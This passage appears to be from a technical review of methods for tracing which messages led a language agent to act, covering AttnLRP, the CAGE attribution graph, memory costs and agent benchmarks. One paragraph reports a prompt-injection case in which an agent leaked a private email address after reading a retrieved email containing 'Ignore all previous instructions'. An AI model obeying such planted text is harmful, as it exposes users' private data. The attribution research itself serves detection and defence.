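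Leaving formatting tokens out of the report could hide an important result. In one maths failure, Tan and colleagues found that the marker at the start of the text accounted for most of the model's preference for the wrong token, while the reasoning in the prompt contributed very little. It is safer to list formatting tokens as a separate group. Their relevance shouldn't be added to the nearest message, because a marker that several teammates share gives no information about any one of them.

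Message length also affects the comparison. Suppose a teammate sends a status report of 500 tokens with an average relevance of 0.01 per token, and another sends a warning of 9 tokens with an average of 0.4. The sums are 5 and 3.6, so the report ranks first by total relevance, although the warning has a much higher average. Liu and colleagues divide the sum by the square root of the number of tokens, which gives 0.22 for the report and 1.2 for the warning.

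For signed relevance, dividing by the square root of the number of tokens equalizes the noise between long and short messages. If irrelevant tokens receive small random shares of either sign, typically 0.05 in size, 500 of them add up to about 1.1 and 9 of them to about 0.15. Dividing each sum by the square root of its token count brings both to about 0.05. Liu and colleagues used unsigned gradients, for which this argument doesn't hold, but the correction still improved their ranking of intermediate evidence on all three models they tested and of original sources on two.

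The plain sum is still the figure to report for each message's share of the lead, and the corrected score helps in deciding which messages to test first. The replacement message in the last step should have the same sender as the original and roughly the same length, so that the test measures the effect of the message's content.

### Weights and memory

AttnLRP needs the weights of the model that acted, so in a team that mixes open and closed models, the analyst can trace only the agents with open weights. Liu and colleagues get around this by running small open models on the record of what the agent read and did. They define the goal as finding evidence in the visible record, not explaining what happened inside the acting model. A relevance map of the small model has the same limit, because it explains the small model and not the one that acted.

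Long prompts need a lot of memory. The agent tasks that Tan and colleagues analysed averaged 12,374 tokens. At that length, a model with 32 layers, 32 attention heads per layer, vectors of 4,096 numbers and two bytes per number needs about 3.2 GB to store one vector per token after each layer. Storing the full table of attention weights takes 306 MB per head, or about 9.8 GB per layer and 314 GB for the whole model.

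The program can avoid storing these tables. If ε is negligible, the AttnLRP rules for attention give the same result as computing ordinary gradients, then halving the gradient of the values and dividing the gradients of the queries and keys by four. In the earlier example with two teammates, gradient times input gave teammate 1's key about 1.65, and a quarter of that is the 0.41 that AttnLRP assigned. The programmer can therefore scale these three gradients outside the attention calculation and use a standard attention routine that works in blocks and never stores the whole table. For everything else, the program can keep only each layer's output and recompute the rest of the layer during the backward pass, which takes roughly as much computation as one more forward pass.

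Tan and colleagues ran the agent tasks on a model with 4 billion parameters. Their tables of time and memory cover a more detailed analysis, which follows relevance between layers, and stop at 1,508 tokens. They do not show how much time and memory a large model would need for a team's conversation of 100,000 tokens.

### When the agent reasons before it acts

Many language agents write out their reasoning before they act. Suppose the robot writes "Teammate 1 reports a fallen shelf in aisle 4. I should wait." and then calls the tool "wait". LRP will probably assign most of that last token's relevance to the robot's own second sentence. This correctly explains the last step, but not which message led the robot to write that sentence, which is what the analyst wanted to know.

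Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address this with a method called CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations). It applies an attribution method to every sentence the model generated, so that each has a score for every earlier sentence in the prompt or the output. Write T_ij for the score of earlier sentence j in explaining sentence i. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and divides by the total:

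A_ij = max(T_ij, 0) / Σₖ max(T_ik, 0)

The shares for each generated sentence now add up to 1. Sentences in the prompt have no shares to pass on, so their rows in the matrix A are zero. The total influence along all paths is

Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix. A contains direct influence, A² contains influence through one intermediate sentence, and so on. The series ends because a sentence can depend only on text that came before it.

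The following shares are invented for the robot. Each row shows what one piece of its output rested on.

| Explained text | Instructions | Teammate 1 | Teammate 2 | Robot's first sentence | Robot's second sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | | |
| Second sentence | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | |
| Action, one pass | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Action, traced back to the prompt | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.12 | | |

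In one pass, teammate 1's warning has a share of only 0.1 in the action, the same as the instructions. But the warning accounts for 0.8 of the first sentence. It also accounts for 0.58 of the second, with 0.1 coming directly and 0.6 × 0.8 through the first sentence. Its total share in the action is 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.58, or about 0.61. The totals in the last row add up to 1, apart from rounding.

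Code should use the closed formula for Y, not the sum that the paper also gives for explaining a single token. Read literally, that sum includes only paths with at most one intermediate step, and it would give teammate 1 a share of 0.32.

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with the usual practice of explaining the chosen output directly, which ignores influence through other generated text. They tested two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 with five attribution methods, based on deletion, gradients or attention. On maths questions with irrelevant sentences added, they measured how many of the relevant sentences received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the influence. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40%. This measure favours methods that spread influence evenly, although some relevant sentences may matter more than others.

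The deletion tests are stronger evidence. CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons, which covered the maths questions, a task of repeating selected facts and questions that require several steps of reasoning. The average improvement was between 11% and 16%, but individual gains varied a lot. For Qwen 3 with 8 billion parameters on the multi-step questions, CAGE lowered the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) from 0.305 to 0.230 when the scores came from deleting sentences. With another scoring method on the fact task, the area only fell from 0.185 to 0.184.

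LRP was not among the five methods, but AttnLRP could supply the attribution scores. The relevance maps of different outputs add up, so one backward pass from the summed output scores of a sentence's tokens covers the whole sentence, and 40 sentences of reasoning would need 40 passes. In free text, there is no obvious alternative to compare each token with, so the analyst could subtract the average output score of the whole vocabulary from each token's score.

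CAGE's main drawback for teams is that it loses the sign of each message's relevance. If teammate 2 argued for driving on, its negative relevance to waiting becomes zero or can even turn into support for waiting. Suppose the robot writes "Teammate 2 is in a hurry, but the aisle is blocked." Teammate 2's message made that sentence more likely, and the sentence made waiting more likely, so CAGE credits teammate 2 with part of the decision to wait. Walker and Ewetz removed negative scores because passing them through several steps can make the totals grow very large and flip their signs. When they kept negative scores and skipped the division, the results got clearly worse with the deletion method but hardly changed with the method that combined attention and gradients. A reasonable compromise is to report the signed one-pass map of the action beside the CAGE totals.

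The same idea could be applied across agents. Teammate 1 wrote its warning because of something it had read, and a backward pass through teammate 1's model would give the shares for the warning. Adding those rows to A would extend the paths to what teammate 1 read. Each row adds up to 1, so the two models' scores can be on different scales. Walker and Ewetz tested only single models, so this extension is a proposal.

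Reasoning also changes the confirmation step. If the analyst replaces teammate 1's warning but leaves the robot's sentence about the fallen shelf in place, the robot will probably still wait. The analyst has to remove the reasoning too and let the model write it again. Models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the analyst has to repeat the run, say 20 times with the warning and 20 without, and count how often the robot waits in each case.

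### Tests on language agents

The closest published test of AttnLRP is by Tan and colleagues. They started with 300 failures of a single agent on GAIA2, a benchmark of long tasks in a simulated environment. Only 17% were usable, mainly because in 68% no rival token repaired the result. In most of the usable cases, the researchers judged that the prompt's relevance map was enough to show what had gone wrong. The most common pattern was too little relevance on important tokens. These judgements were partly subjective. On the study's other three benchmarks, which covered instructions, maths and coding, two annotators gave the same label in only 47% to 71% of cases before they agreed on definitions.

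Tan and colleagues also masked the most relevant tokens, one after another, until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. Across 60 failures from all four benchmarks, they had to mask an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with CP-LRP and 3.7 with plain gradients. With only 60 cases, the difference between the two LRP methods is too small to show which is better. The test has no random baseline and no separate result for the agent tasks, and a model that no longer prefers the wrong token may still choose another wrong one.

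One of their analyses comes close to summing relevance by message. On the instruction-following tasks, they compared the relevance of the constraint, the rest of the request and the model's own answer so far. The constraint did not count against the wrong token in the smallest model, but it clearly did in two larger models, which usually avoided the mistake. When a larger model still failed, the three parts had nearly the same relevance as in the smallest model.

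*The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces an agent's action by rerunning the model. The method shows the model the agent's history one step at a time and records how much each step raises the log-probability of the action the agent eventually took. Within the most influential steps, it then scores each sentence by how much the probability falls when that sentence is removed, plus how well the sentence supports the action on its own. In one case, an agent with access to private email leaked an address, and the method traced the leak to a retrieved email, specifically to the sentence beginning "Ignore all previous instructions".

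The step-by-step part depends on the order of events. If two teammates send the same warning, the first may raise the probability a lot and the second hardly at all, and swapping their order would swap the credit.

Their test used Llama 3.1 70B and eight single-agent histories, seven of them written for the test. Five people marked the sentences they thought had led to the action, and a sentence counted as correct only if all five had marked it. The top-ranked sentence was correct in 94% of cases for the combined score, and in 81% for both leave-one-out and ContextCite, which deletes random sets of sentences and fits a linear model to the results. These percentages match 15/16 and 13/16, so the gap is probably two cases out of 16. The marks also reflect only which causes people found plausible.

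The table lists a score of 0.0230 for gradient saliency, although the method had a correct sentence in its top three every time. The score excludes some long cases that ran out of memory. With 16 or fewer cases, even one hit would give at least 0.0625, so a score of 0.0230 is impossible. It probably contains a mistyped digit, since 12 correct out of 13 would be about 0.923. Qian and colleagues did not test LRP.

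Two larger benchmarks followed. The one by Chen, Sun and colleagues contains more than 1,300 annotated histories of useful actions, unsafe actions and refusals. Each history has one main cause, and some unsafe actions also have an ordered chain of further steps. The benchmark's two reference methods are again step-by-step replay and leave-one-out. Liu and colleagues object that a single main cause is too coarse, because a tool's name and its arguments can have different sources. Their benchmark, A³Bench, therefore pairs each action with a question, such as which policy the action followed or where a parameter came from. It has 1,396 questions.

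The paper's own method takes the gradient of the A-or-B choice described above and gives more weight to tokens that resemble the question. The paper tests it on three small open models, using 1,041 held-out questions about actions by the closed model GPT-4.1. The table shows how often each method ranked the right source first.

| Small model | Gradient with question | Leave-one-out | ContextCite |
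|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 38% | 45% | 42% |
| Granite 3.3-2B | 57% | 32% | 38% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 54% | 34% | 37% |

The comparison favours the first column because the other two methods aren't given the question. Combining the three small models, with a language model to settle disagreements, raised the figure to 64%. The best large model that only read the history and answered reached 60%. In a separate test on actions by open models, some small models ranked sources better than the model that had acted did. A high score on the benchmark therefore shows that a method can find the right evidence in the text, but not that the acting model used that evidence.

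Liu and colleagues also tested their method on Who&When, a collection of failures by teams of language agents. The method identified the exact step that caused the failure in 24% of the automatically generated cases, against 19% for random guessing, and in 16% of the hand-made cases, against 4%. Of these studies, this one comes closest to explaining a team's behavior, but its method uses gradients and searches a whole record for the mistake rather than tracing what one agent took from another's message.

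One search of the preprint literature found no test of AttnLRP on messages between agents, which is only weak evidence that none exists. Tool-call arguments would suit a test with planted evidence, because the robot would have to copy the aisle number from the one message that contains it. The test could then add teammates, lengthen the messages and have the robot reason before the call, recording when AttnLRP stops ranking that message first.
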